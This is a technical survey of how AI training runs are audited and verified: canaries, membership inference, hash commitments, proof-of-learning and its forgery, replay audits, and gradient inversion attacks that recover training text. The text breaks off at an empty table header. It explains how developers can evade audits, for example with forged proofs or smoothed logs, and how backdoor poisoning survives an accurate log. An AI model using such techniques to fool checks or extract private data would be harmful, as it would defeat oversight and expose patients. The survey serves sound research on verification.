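The developer should also record how often each canary appears, since a canary inserted ten times measures the leakage of text that occurs ten times. Automatic data cleaning can distort the result by removing canaries. In a test in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a defence filtered out about 75% of the mislabelled images used as canaries, which substantially reduced the measured ε. The lower ε is weak evidence about the leakage of private examples that look ordinary enough to pass the filter.

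Canaries in the same run can also interfere with one another and become harder to detect. Dagréou and colleagues address this by optimising each canary to be easy to detect while having little effect on the others. Some audits use weights from during training to check whether an update moved them in the direction of a canary's gradient. If the developer did not save the weights at those steps, the auditor needs an exact replay of the training run.

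### Auditing a run that nobody prepared

*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein et al., 2026) shows how to get a lower bound on leakage without planting anything in the training data. The auditor uses the model's losses to try to distinguish texts that were in the training data (members) from texts that were not (non-members). However, the two groups may differ for other reasons. If the members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, anyone can tell them apart by subject and vocabulary, even if the model leaks nothing.

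To correct for this, the auditor trains a separate classifier to estimate the probability π that a text is a member from the text alone. In one version of the method, the auditor keeps each guess with probability

min(π, 1 − π) / max(π, 1 − π)

and discards it otherwise. If π is 0.5, the text gives no clue, and the auditor always keeps the guess. If π is 0.8, the auditor keeps it a quarter of the time, and if π is 0.99, only 1% of the time. The number of correct guesses left then gives a lower bound, as in an audit with one training run.

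Cebere and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles for many passes, with text from another model as non-members. They measured leakage as μ, where 0 means an attacker does no better than chance. The lower bound on μ was at least 0.17 after 37 passes and at least 0.67 after 150. At a μ of 0.67, the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, could correctly tell whether a text was in the data about 63% of the time. Without the correction, the audit would have put μ at 1.86 after 150 passes.

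The method assumes that the auditor knows for certain which texts were members, that the texts are independent of one another, and that the two groups overlap enough for a fair comparison. It also assumes that the estimates of π do not understate the differences between the groups. Nobody can prove this last assumption, but a critic can disprove it by building a better classifier. When Cebere and colleagues tried to compare Enron emails with emails from a spam collection, a classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and the lower bound fell to 0. The audit therefore found no evidence of leakage, but this does not show that the model was safe.

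A developer can avoid most of these problems by setting aside a random sample of the data before training. For the example run, 10,000 sequences would take up 40 MB. Because they would come from the same source as the training data, the auditor could use the simpler calculation for one training run. But random selection is not enough if the data contain near-copies. Cebere and colleagues give the example of wildlife photographs taken moments apart. A photograph left out of training may be almost identical to one used in it. The developer should therefore set aside whole groups of related examples.

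### What language models can recite

Membership inference reveals only whether a text was in the data, whereas *extraction* gets the model to produce the text itself, usually by prompting it with the beginning. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. Larger models memorise more, as do models trained repeatedly on the same text, and researchers have reconstructed some books almost completely from models with public weights, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026). *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence that models can also piece a text together from passages that only partly overlap, so deleting one copy may not stop a model from reproducing it.

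Many extraction tests let the model choose only the most likely token each time, and this can miss memorised text. Suppose the model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the remaining one 0.4 and a different token 0.6. The test would never produce the passage. If the model chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, it would produce the whole passage about 24% of the time. An auditor can calculate this without generating anything, because the probability of a passage is

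exp(−sum of the losses on its tokens)

These losses come from the finished model, so an auditor with the weights and the text can compute them at any time. The losses saved during training can't replace them, because they come from earlier versions of the model.

A model can assign a high probability to a passage it has not memorised. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) criticises studies that count short, predictable passages as memorised, or that use prompts which give away the answer. It recommends measuring the same probability for similar texts that were not in the training data. For example, if a model reproduces a standard clause from a hospital letter just as readily when that letter was not in the data, the clause is no evidence that the model memorised a patient's file. The sequences set aside before training suit this comparison, but only if the developer recorded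 which ones they were.

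## How can an outsider check that the records are true?

The developer who trains a model also writes the execution log, saves the checkpoints and fills in the privacy ledger. A developer who trained on stolen medical files has a reason to leave them out of the log. Even an honest developer's log may be wrong if someone broke into the training machines.

An outside auditor can learn a good deal from training records if the developer had to commit to a final version before knowing which ones the auditor would check. The auditor can then repeat parts of the computation and compare the results with the records.

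### Fixing the records in advance

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same string, changing one letter gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. If a developer publishes the hash of a log today and hands over a different log next year, an auditor will see that the hashes don't match. A hash published for this purpose is called a *commitment*. It reveals almost nothing about a long file, but someone could guess a short record, such as a single loss, by hashing every likely value. Adding a secret random number to the record before hashing prevents this.

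A training run produces records over days or weeks, and the developer can link them in a *hash chain*:

cₜ = H(record of step t, cₜ₋₁)

Each hash depends on its own record and all the earlier ones. If the developer of the example run later alters the record of step 438, the hash for that step and the 562 hashes after it change. Publishing the last hash therefore commits the developer to all 1,000 records and their order.

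Checking one early record against the end of a chain means recomputing all the later hashes. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The program hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, is left. With eight records, an auditor who has the third one can recompute the root using three other hashes, which cover the fourth record, the first two records and the last four. For the example run's million sequences, 20 hashes (640 bytes) are enough to prove that a sequence belongs to the committed dataset, without revealing any other sequence.

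A commitment prevents later changes, but it doesn't make a record true. A developer can invent a loss of 2.31 for a step that never took place and hash the false record. Committing to a dataset proves that the developer had it by a certain date, but the model may have trained on something else as well. The date is credible only if an outside party or a public register holds the hash.

### Proof-of-learning

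*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini et al., 2021) proposes a way to test whether a training record is true by repeating parts of the training. The method was meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove who trained it, and to let a company check the part of its training that it paid to run on outside machines. The developer saves the weights every k steps, along with the settings, the list of examples in each step and hashes of those examples. It then encrypts and signs this record and publishes it with a date.

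The verifier starts with the initial weights. If the developer claims that they were random, the verifier runs a statistical test to check whether they look like draws from the stated distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own proof. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random start.

Next, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between saved checkpoints and replays the stretches with the largest movements. Honest updates tend to be small, whereas an invented history probably has to jump somewhere. The replay counts as a match if

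distance between the replayed and the saved weights ≤ δ

The tolerance δ allows for rounding differences between machines, but it also lets a dishonest developer make small changes undetected. Suppose honest replays of a 100-step stretch land within 0.1 of the saved weights, and the verifier sets δ to 0.2 to avoid accusing honest developers. A dishonest developer could then shift the weights by 0.1 in a chosen direction during each stretch. Over ten stretches, these shifts could move the model by as much as 1 without failing any check.

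Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forging a proof could take a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. Their group included most of the team that had proposed proof-of-learning. They explained that the tolerance must be larger than the rounding noise but much smaller than any dishonest change. In their view, nobody understands how noise affects training well enough to choose a safe value. Checking only the largest updates weakens verification further, because a forger who knows the rule can influence which steps the verifier checks.

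A carefully set tolerance would catch the forged batches that Suliman and colleagues measured, but it might miss better forgeries. Fang and colleagues also noted that nobody has proved that inventing a training history for a finished model takes as much computation as training it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed attack-resistant proof-of-learning as a goal for future research.

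### Tying the run to its data

Proof-of-learning assumes that a dishonest developer wants to avoid the work of training. But a developer who is hiding the use of forbidden data has already done that work, and may be willing to do more to keep the data hidden. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore defines a stricter goal, *proof-of-training-data*, which should hold even if the developer uses more computation on the deception than on the original training run.

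Their first tool takes the choice of random seed away from the developer. The program computes it from the data:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here the d are the training examples, and r is a number that the developer may vary to run several experiments. The seed determines both the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example produces an unrelated order, which the saved checkpoints would not fit, so developers can't substitute a clean dataset afterwards. They also can't design an example to push the weights in a particular direction, because they don't know what the weights will be when the program reaches that example.

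This precaution is useful even when replay is exact. A developer who can choose the order of the data can steer training by arranging ordinary examples. A replay would not reveal this, because the program did use the examples in that order.

The second tool tests whether each checkpoint came from the data listed for it. Choi and colleagues found that language models briefly overfit to the text they have just trained on. For an example d and weights W, they measured memorisation as

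M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

Suppose the average loss on held-out text is 3.0 at two neighbouring checkpoints, while the loss on one sequence falls from 3.1 to 2.8. The sequence's memorisation, which is the average loss minus its own loss, rises from −0.1 to 0.2. This suggests that the model trained on the sequence between the two checkpoints. If someone had faked the second checkpoint by averaging two others, this rise would be missing.

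The same measurement can limit how much of the listed data a developer could have skipped. Skipped examples behave like held-out ones, and by definition 10% of held-out examples fall in the bottom tenth of rises for held-out text. If only 5% of the examples listed for a stretch of training fall in that range, the developer can have skipped at most about half of them. A high percentage doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything, but the auditor can use it to choose which stretch to replay.

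The main tests used a language model with 124 million weights, trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. Using 1% of the examples in each stretch between checkpoints, the new checks took 1.3% as much computation as training. They detected invented checkpoints and histories that joined two separate runs.

Undeclared data is harder to detect, because the auditor can't measure how well the model memorised a text without having that text. In the experiments, replaying a stretch of training revealed added data even when it made up only 5% of the stretch. But the auditor has to choose the right stretch, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few places would go undetected. Their method therefore can't rule out a backdoor, which may need only about 250 documents. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the answers used for training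 don't exist yet when the program computes the seed.

### Sealing the log before choosing what to check

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, replace the tolerance with exact replay and choose the steps at random after the developer has committed to everything. Their system audits fine-tuning that a client pays an outside provider to do. The provider uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices. An audit has five stages:

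1. The client and the provider fix the base model, the settings, the number of checks and a Merkle root of the data.
2. At every step, the provider hashes a record of the training state before and after, the batch, the loss, the learning rate and the size of the update. These hashes form a chain. Every five steps the provider also saves the full training state.
3. After the last step, the provider seals the log by publishing the end of the chain, a Merkle root of all the records and a hash of the final weights.
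4. A public source of random numbers then determines which steps the auditor will check.
5. For each chosen step, the auditor loads the last checkpoint before it, replays the run up to that step and compares everything with the sealed records, bit for bit.

The provider must seal the log before the steps to be checked are chosen, because otherwise it could compute those steps honestly and fake the rest. It must also be unable to seal several versions of the log and keep one where the random draw misses the faked steps. The working prototype used random numbers generated on the auditor's side, so it hasn't tested that part of the design.

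The chance of catching a fault follows from counting. Suppose k of N steps are faulty and the auditor checks s different steps. The first check misses with probability (N − k)/N. If it does, N − 1 steps remain, of which N − 1 − k are correct, and so on. The probability of choosing at least one faulty step is therefore

P = 1 − (N − k)/N · (N − k − 1)/(N − 1) · … · (N − k − s + 1)/(N − s + 1)

For 200 steps and 10 checks, this gives:

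| Faulty steps | Chance of choosing at least one | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 180 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 74 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 41 |

The actual chance of detection is somewhat higher, because a replay also checks the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. But a single altered step is still hard to find, even if it changes the whole model. The later steps start from the altered weights and can be computed correctly from there, so only a replay of the altered step shows a mismatch.

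Random checks are much better at catching large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If 5% of the steps are faulty, about 45 checks give a 90% chance of including at least one of them, however long the run is. Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection. If the chance is 5%, the penalty must be more than 19 times the gain to make cheating unprofitable, while at 40.85%, 1.45 times is enough. This assumes that someone can enforce the penalty.

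Xia and colleagues tried the system on a language model with 7 billion weights. During 100 steps of training, they falsified one loss and one update size, and skipped one update. Ten steps were chosen at random for the audit, including two of the three faulty ones. The first seven passed. At the eighth, step 35, the recorded update size was 0 but the replayed one was 0.085, so the audit stopped. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults caught both.

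Recording all this slowed training of a model with 7 billion weights by 13.4% to 49.9%, and the slowdown was greater with longer texts. Hashing and saving accounted for less than one percentage point, and deterministic arithmetic for the rest. DeepSeek reports running deterministic arithmetic with minimal overhead, so better software may reduce the slowdown considerably. In separate tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 steps on the same type of hardware and software, and all of them matched exactly.

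### Choosing where to look

An auditor could save work by concentrating on suspicious training steps. Xia and colleagues ranked the steps by how unusual their recorded loss changes and update sizes were. They took 80% of the steps they checked from the top 15% of this ranking, or the whole group if it was too small, and the rest from all the remaining steps.

To measure the savings, they planted faults in a model with 1.5 billion weights and calculated how many checks would give a 90% chance of choosing a faulty step. They then timed audits of that size on a 100-step run with no faults, so that no audit ended early.

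| Planted faults | Checks, uniform | Checks, guided | Median time, uniform | Median time, guided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high at 5 steps | 37 | 12 | 265 s | 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high at 10 steps | 20 | 6 | 189 s | 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | 265 s | 365 s | +38% |

A learning rate that is much too high leaves a visible trace in the records. None of the skipped updates reached the top group, so the guided audit's 15 checks there could not find one. In similar runs of the 7-billion-weight model, with 200 steps and five faults, ten guided checks had a 64% chance of including at least one step with a wrong learning rate. For skipped updates, the chance was 5% in two of three runs, compared with 23% for uniform sampling.

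These savings are close to a best case because the calculation used the positions of the planted faults, which a real auditor doesn't know. The provider also writes the numbers that determine the ranking. When Xia and colleagues replaced the numbers at the faulty steps with smoother ones, none of those steps reached the top group. This is a milder version of the weakness that Fang and colleagues found in proof-of-learning, and it makes uniform sampling the safer default.

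For such a short run, it may be simpler to replay everything. When the prototype checked all 100 steps separately, it replayed 395 steps in 766 seconds because it kept returning to earlier checkpoints. At the same speed, replaying the run once in order would check every step in about 200 seconds, less time than the uniform audit with 37 checks.

Longer runs give an auditor more reason to sample, but full pretraining has much larger checkpoints than LoRA. The LoRA checkpoint for the 7-billion-weight model took 61 MB because it contained only the state of the added matrices. In the example run, saving a full checkpoint every five steps would take 2.4 TB. If checkpoints were saved every 100 steps, replaying from the preceding checkpoint to each of ten random steps would take about 505 steps of computation and cover a given faulty step a little under 40% of the time. It would be better to pick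 five of the ten stretches between checkpoints at random and replay them completely, which takes 500 steps and finds a single faulty step half the time. An auditor with no clue to the faulty step's position would have to replay 90% of the run for a 90% chance of finding it.

### Checking without handing everything over

In all these methods the auditor sees training data and weights, which many developers regard as their most valuable secrets. Choi and colleagues suggest doing the replay on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside. Three other approaches change who has to see the data and who has to be honest:

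| Method | Who sees the data and weights | Who or what must be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Replay by an auditor | The auditor, for the parts replayed | The auditor |
| Refereed replay | A second trainer, and a referee for the disputed step | At least one trainer, and the referee |
| Trusted hardware | In principle, nobody else | The chip maker and the protected program |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody else | The cryptography, and the exact statement it proves |

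In *refereed replay*, two parties carry out the same training run and publish a hash of the state after each step. If their final hashes match, the client accepts the result. If they differ, a referee looks for the first step where the two disagree. In the example run, the referee starts by comparing the hashes at step 500 and keeps halving the range, which takes about ten comparisons. Both parties agree on the state before the disputed step, so the referee only has to repeat that step to see who is wrong.

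Refereed replay requires someone to pay for a second training run, and it can't detect cheating if the two trainers collude. The arithmetic must also be reproducible, or two honest trainers could get different results and end up in a dispute. Verde, a 2025 system for refereed replay, uses the same library of reproducible operations as Open-1B. The fivefold slowdown in training Open-1B's 1.61 billion weights is therefore a reasonable guide to how much this arithmetic slows full pretraining.

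*Trusted hardware* runs a program in a protected part of a processor, called an enclave, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip signs a statement of which program it ran. An auditor who accepts the signature doesn't need to see the data, but a flaw in the chip or a stolen signing key would make false statements look genuine. AFTUNE, a 2026 system described by Xia and colleagues, combines an enclave with recomputing sampled parts of the training from occasional checkpoints, so the enclave doesn't have to check every step.

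A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that a computation was correct, which reveals nothing else about the data or weights used. It suits a developer who wants to keep these secret, but creating the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. VeriLoRA (2026) reports that proving LoRA fine-tuning takes 122 to 249 seconds per training step, or 34 to 69 hours for 1,000 steps. One deterministic LoRA step on a 7-billion-weight model took 3.47 seconds in Xia and colleagues' tests, though the hardware and batch sizes may not be comparable. Pretraining would be even harder to prove, because every weight changes.

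An older system, VeriML, reduces this work by proving only a random selection of steps, so the odds in the sampling table apply to it too. The proof must also cover the whole step, including the gradients, the optimizer and the link to the committed data, because a correct proof of part of the arithmetic is little evidence that the rest is correct. Xia and colleagues cite a pilot on a small model in which two of 17 components failed, both in the attention part.

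For large models, exact replay currently looks like the most practical choice if the developer will let an auditor see the data. Zero-knowledge proofs are more realistic for small fine-tuning jobs where neither side can share anything.

### A true record of a harmful run

Replaying the training run does not reveal poisoned data that the developer has declared. Suppose the example run's dataset contains 250 poisoned documents. If the developer commits to the dataset, trains on it exactly as declared and seals an accurate log, every replay will match, and the finished model will still have a backdoor. Xia and colleagues included poisoned but declared data in their simulations, and the audit never detected it, as they expected. Catching it would require the screening and tracing methods for poisoned data.

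A successful audit makes those methods more dependable, because the investigator knows that the responsible examples are somewhere in the committed data. Donaghy and colleagues similarly claim that an audit of Open-1B doesn't remove the model's biases but shows exactly which data could have caused them. This assurance is weaker if the auditor checks only a sample of the training steps, since a few steps with undeclared data may have gone unnoticed.

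The auditor also has to confirm that the audited model is the one in use. Anyone with a copy of the deployed weights can hash them and compare the result with the sealed hash. If the developer only offers the model through a website, an outsider needs either access to the developer's servers or an attestation from trusted hardware.

Replay can't test records of events outside the computer, such as a patient giving consent, a certain supplier providing a document or a human rater preferring one answer to another. Training works just as well when such a record is false, and every hash still matches. The people involved need to confirm these records. For example, a data supplier could sign a hash of each delivery and keep a copy, so that neither side could later change its account of what the supplier sent.

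## What do the records themselves give away, and who should hold them?

An auditor needs the training data, the checkpoints and the execution log to replay a run, and anyone who steals these records has the patients' letters. Developers will presumably guard the letters, but they may protect gradients, checkpoints and vote counts less carefully because these contain no readable text. Attackers can still use them to recover private information.

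### Recovering an input from its gradient

Suppose a model with a single layer predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital. It multiplies each entry of the patient's file x by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called the bias. If the loss is half the squared error, then

gradient for the weights = (prediction − actual stay) · x

gradient for the bias = prediction − actual stay

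A patient aged 54 who weighs 80 kg and has tested positive for HIV has the file (54, 80, 1). If the prediction is half a day too high, the weight gradient is (27, 40, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. An attacker can recover the exact file by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient, without needing the model.

Averaging over a batch makes this harder. Suppose the batch also contains the file (30, 60, 0), for which the prediction is one day too high. The average gradients are (28.5, 50, 0.25) for the weights and 0.75 for the bias, and dividing the first by the second gives (38, 66.7, 0.33), which describes neither patient. But if the layer has several outputs, each output's gradients mix the two files in different proportions, which gives the attacker more equations.

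For deeper networks, the attacker can start with a random image, compute the gradient it would produce, and keep adjusting the image until this gradient matches the real one. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) reported recovering images that matched the originals pixel for pixel and text that matched token for token. Most research on these attacks concerns federated learning, where participants send gradients to a server. A thief who copies a developer's saved gradients and the weights from the same step has the same information as that server.

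The attack can fail even for a single image. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tried it on three networks that detect objects in photographs and recovered only noise or faint colour. For one network, a small step towards the true image made the gradients match less well at 52% of the points tested, so an attacker could not rely on the match to find the image.

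### Why text is easier to recover

Text consists of tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker can test whether each one was in a training batch. *DAGER* (2024) does this with gradients from the attention part of a language model's first two blocks. The model represents each token as a vector called an embedding, and every column of the first block's gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the tokens in the batch. If the batch has fewer tokens than the width of the model, these columns cover only part of the space of possible vectors. For example, if the width is three and the batch has two tokens, the columns all lie on one plane. The embedding of a token that was not in the batch would lie on that plane only by coincidence.

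The program tries every token in the vocabulary and keeps those that fit. It then uses the second block's gradient to put them in order, extending each sentence one token at a time.

With GPT-2, which has a width of 768, *DAGER* recovered from gradients 98% of the words in batches of 32 film-review sentences, but none in batches of 128. With a LLaMa-2 model of width 4,096, it recovered 99.7% in batches of 128. Larger models can therefore be more exposed, because their gradients can hold information about more tokens.

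The example run has a width of 2,048. Its batch gradients combine about a million tokens and its microbatch gradients combine 8,192, both well above the limit for exact recovery. But a per-example gradient covers only 1,024 tokens, which is below it. A developer who saves uncompressed per-example gradients for attribution may therefore be saving the training text in recoverable form.

Later attacks can handle more mixing. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences, computes a gradient for each, and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the real one. On batches of 16 long film reviews, it scored 76.4 out of 100 on a measure of how many words appear in the right order, compared with 31.6 for *DAGER*. It still recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128. The example run uses far larger batches, with 1,000 sequences in each step, but fine-tuning often uses small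 ones.

### Does compression protect the text?

Developers who keep per-example gradients will probably compress them. *Trustworthiness of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Distributed Learning* (2024) argues that compression can prevent recovery of the training data, because low-rank approximations lose information and keeping only the largest entries changes the gradient's direction. *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* (2022) presents an attack on image classifiers that accounts for such changes, and warns against assuming that compression also protects privacy.

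The results for language models support the warning. *DAGER* recovered over 99% of the words from models using 16-bit numbers, and about 94% to 95% from LoRA updates, which cover only small added matrices. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered 99.7% of the tokens from LoRA gradients for batches of 8 texts in one dataset, and 45.9% for batches of 64. But *MineGrad* relies on maliciously altering the model's weights beforehand, as Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*. Their attack on images doesn't alter the weights, but it lets the server add trainable position information to each block. On small photographs, this reduced the squared error of the reconstructions roughly tenfold. A thief who finds an archive after training can't make either change, so both results probably overstate the danger to stored records.

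These attacks did not target LoRIF's format, whose two short lists per weight matrix would give *DAGER*'s test very little information to use. However, the lists for one sequence of the example run take up 43 KB, and the text itself only 4 KB. The compressed record is therefore large enough to contain the whole text, so being smaller than the original gradient doesn't make it safe.

An attacker who can guess most of a text has an easier task. Suppose a hospital letter follows a standard form, and the attacker wants to know which of 1,000 patients received which of 500 diagnoses. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for their attribution library, computing gradients for all 500,000 possible letters would take about an hour on four GPUs. The attacker could then compress the gradients and look for a match in the archive. The attack requires the model's weights and the random numbers used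 for the projection, so the developer should keep those numbers secret and store them separately from the gradients.

### What checkpoints and vote counts add

Membership inference usually starts from the finished model, but a series of checkpoints gives an attacker more evidence. Suppose that, compared with similar letters, a patient's letter has a loss 0.1 higher at step 400, 0.3 lower at step 500, and 0.02 lower at the end. The final difference is too small to reveal much, but the earlier drop suggests that the model trained on the letter between steps 400 and 500 and then largely forgot it. Choi and colleagues use the same temporary drop in loss to check a developer's records.

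Pollock and colleagues describe privacy audits that use the average or maximum of an example's losses over the training run. An attacker with the same records can do the same. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) found that gradients revealed much more about whether an example was in the training data than the outputs of a network's layers did.

Full checkpoints from consecutive steps also reveal the batch gradient g, because an attacker can solve Adam's update rule for it:

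g = (m_new − 0.9 · m_old) / 0.1

If m rises from 0.2 to 0.21, for example, the gradient was (0.21 − 0.9 × 0.2) / 0.1 = 0.3. Developers who save the moments at every step have therefore saved every batch gradient, apart from rounding. Checkpoints 100 steps apart don't allow this calculation, which is a privacy reason not to save them more often than an audit requires.

The vote counts in PATE carry a different risk, because they can reveal something about the person whose file the teachers are classifying. If few of the training patients were over 80, the teachers' votes may be more evenly split for patients of that age, so a close vote is a hint that the patient is old. Differential privacy for the training data doesn't protect this patient, because their file was never in that data.

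An outsider may be able to estimate the vote counts even without the log. In the earlier example, the vote was 130 to 120. Someone who submits the same file 1,000 times, with fresh noise each time, can use the share of reversed answers to estimate the 10-vote margin to within about 4 votes. The developer can prevent this by returning the same answer whenever someone repeats a question. Anyone who steals the log would still have the exact counts, so the log should not identify the patients.

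### Records that outlive a deleted example

Suppose a patient withdraws a letter that the example run used in step 438. The developer deletes the text and replays the run without it. The execution log still contains the letter's identifier, and the six old checkpoints from step 500 onwards were trained on the letter. If the developer stored the letter's gradient, someone may be able to recover the text from it. X warns that removing an example from the data used for replay doesn't erase it from backups, caches or checkpoints.

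X suggests replacing identifiers in the log with keyed pseudonyms, such as hashes that also depend on a secret key, since anyone could guess a patient number from its ordinary hash. Giving every sequence its own 16-byte key takes 16 MB for the example run and lets the developer destroy a patient's key when deleting the letter. The pseudonym still marks the letter's place in the batch, so replay works, but nobody can then use it to identify the patient. However, an auditor can no longer check that the developer removed the right letter.

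A redacted data store, from which the developer has removed the withdrawn examples, is enough to reproduce the new model. But it can't reproduce the old one, because any replay of step 438 as it originally happened needs the missing letter. If the developer also deletes the six old checkpoints, the weights from those points are lost. An auditor may still need them if the old model gave someone harmful advice before the deletion. **Deleting data can therefore turn a recomputable record into one that nobody can recover.**

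Someone who supplied poisoned documents could exploit this by withdrawing them before an investigator traces the backdoor. If the developer kept a hash of each deleted document, with a secret random number added, an investigator with a copy of the document could still confirm that it was in the data.

The developer could also give records expiry dates. If the checkpoints are deleted after a year, a thief has less time to steal them, but an auditor who discovers a backdoor in the thirteenth month may have nothing to examine. The auditor can still recompute the checkpoints if the initial state, the log and the data remain and replay is exact. But a thief who steals those records can do the same, so expiry dates protect privacy most when they make an audit harder.

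### Who should see the records?

Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A competitor with a full checkpoint could continue the training, and one with the execution log could see how the developer ordered the data and set the learning rate. But auditors often don't know at the start which records they will need.

An auditor has the most freedom when given all the records. The auditor can follow an unexpected lead, try a new attribution method and repeat any calculation without the developer knowing what the investigation has found. But handing over the records also creates a second copy of the data and weights, which the auditor has to protect as securely as the developer does. That would be difficult for a university group or a small auditing firm.

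With supervised access, the auditor works on the developer's premises, and the developer checks what leaves the building. This protects secrets better, but the developer can see what the auditor is looking for and may limit the time or the questions. The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents had limits on both. Because the developer also controls the machines that produce the answers, an auditor should bring a trusted program for computing hashes and use it to check the files against commitments made before the investigation.

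Cryptography can let an auditor get an answer without seeing the records. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) presents Arc, a system that does this for models trained on private data from several owners. Arc uses *multi-party computation*, in which several computers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. For example, the secret number 7 could be split into two shares that add up to it, with one computer holding 12 and another −5. Neither share reveals the secret, but the computers can add and multiply such numbers by working on the shares and exchanging messages.

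Suppose several banks train a credit model together, and a rejected applicant wants to know which bank's data contributed most to the decision. Arc would handle this as follows:

1. Before training, each bank commits to its data. After training, the system issues a receipt that links these commitments to the model.
2. When the applicant gets a decision, the system adds commitments to the application and the result.
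3. If the applicant requests an audit, the banks and the model's owner supply their data and weights again as secret inputs.
4. The system checks these inputs against the receipt, runs an approved audit calculation, and gives the applicant only the answer.

Lycklama and colleagues argue that even a trustworthy auditor needs such receipts, because without them a bank could submit different data for the audit than it used for training. If an input doesn't match, or a participant interrupts the audit, Arc identifies a party at fault. They report that their input check is up to 10,000 times faster than the alternatives they tested, but this speedup does not apply to the whole audit. Multi-party computation also becomes very slow as more parties take part. If the model was not trained with multi-party computation, Arc needs a separate proof that the training was done correctly, such as a zero-knowledge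 proof.

Arc also makes deletion harder. If a bank has erased a customer's file since training, its data no longer match the receipt, and the system would treat the bank as at fault. Arc requires someone to approve each type of calculation in advance, which works for a narrow question about one credit decision, but not for an investigator who suspects that something is wrong with a model and needs to explore the records.

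Even an audit that returns only an answer can reveal private data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) tested explanations that list the five training examples with the most influence on a prediction. A training example often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same example, so someone who submits a person's file may find it in the list. This simple test exposed a quarter of each dataset on average, and two thirds of a hospital dataset. It would be much safer to give the rejected applicant the name of the bank than a list of its customers.

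## What do developers keep now, and what does the law require?

A few developers publish most of their training records, but most publish very little. The law mainly requires documents that describe the training, which are much less useful to an auditor than the records themselves.

### What open projects publish

Donaghy and colleagues call a model open source if its developer releases the weights, the training data and the recipe. They name four such projects: Pythia, a family of models built for research on training; OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI; Apertus, from a group of Swiss universities; and Marin, which began at Stanford. The table compares these four with Donaghy and colleagues' own model, Open-1B.

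| Project | Training data | Data order | Checkpoints | Optimizer moments | Training logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Public | Public, and the same for every model size | Every 1,000 steps, plus 11 from the first 512 steps | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| OLMo 2 | Public | Recomputable from public files | Mostly every 1,000 steps | Public | Public |
| Apertus | Public scripts rebuild it | Not confirmed | Some public, interval not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
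| Marin | Public | Not confirmed | Some public, interval not confirmed | Not confirmed | Public |
| Open-1B | Public | Recomputable from the seed | Every 100 steps | Public | Hashes for every step |

Pythia's models trained on about a million sequences between regular checkpoints, as many as in the whole example run. To find out more precisely when a feature appeared, an auditor would have to restart training from the earlier checkpoint, which requires the optimizer's moments.

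According to Donaghy and colleagues, nobody can reproduce the four older projects' training exactly, because rounding differences lead to slightly different weights. This is a minor problem for an auditor who trusts the developer and wants to know which examples shaped an answer, but a more serious one for an auditor who suspects the developer left some data out of the published set.

Developers of *open-weight* models, such as Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM, release the final weights but keep some or all of the data and methods secret. An outsider can compute such a model's activations and its loss on any text, but can't search the unreleased training data.

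### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep even the weights of their main models secret. Donaghy and colleagues note that users of these models can't find out the architecture or how training arrived at the final weights. The following points about their records are therefore unknown to outsiders:

- how many checkpoints they keep after a run, and whether these include the optimizer's moments
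- whether they keep the order of the data and the random seeds
- whether they record which model wrote each piece of synthetic training data
- how long they keep any of this

Developers almost certainly save full checkpoints during training, since a hardware failure would otherwise force them to start again. After training ends, they no longer need the checkpoints for this purpose and have a clear incentive to delete most of them, since each full checkpoint of a model with a trillion weights would take 12 TB at the example run's 12 bytes per weight.

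Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documenting their data and training as slow and optional, partly because they work on several projects at once. They also describe a lack of effective logging. Some of the research they cite is several years old, so practice may have improved since the European Union's rules took effect.

### The EU's documentation rules

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, and for *high-risk* systems, which include many used in hiring, education and healthcare. The table shows the main duties to keep or publish records.

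| Duty | Covers | Minimum time to keep it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
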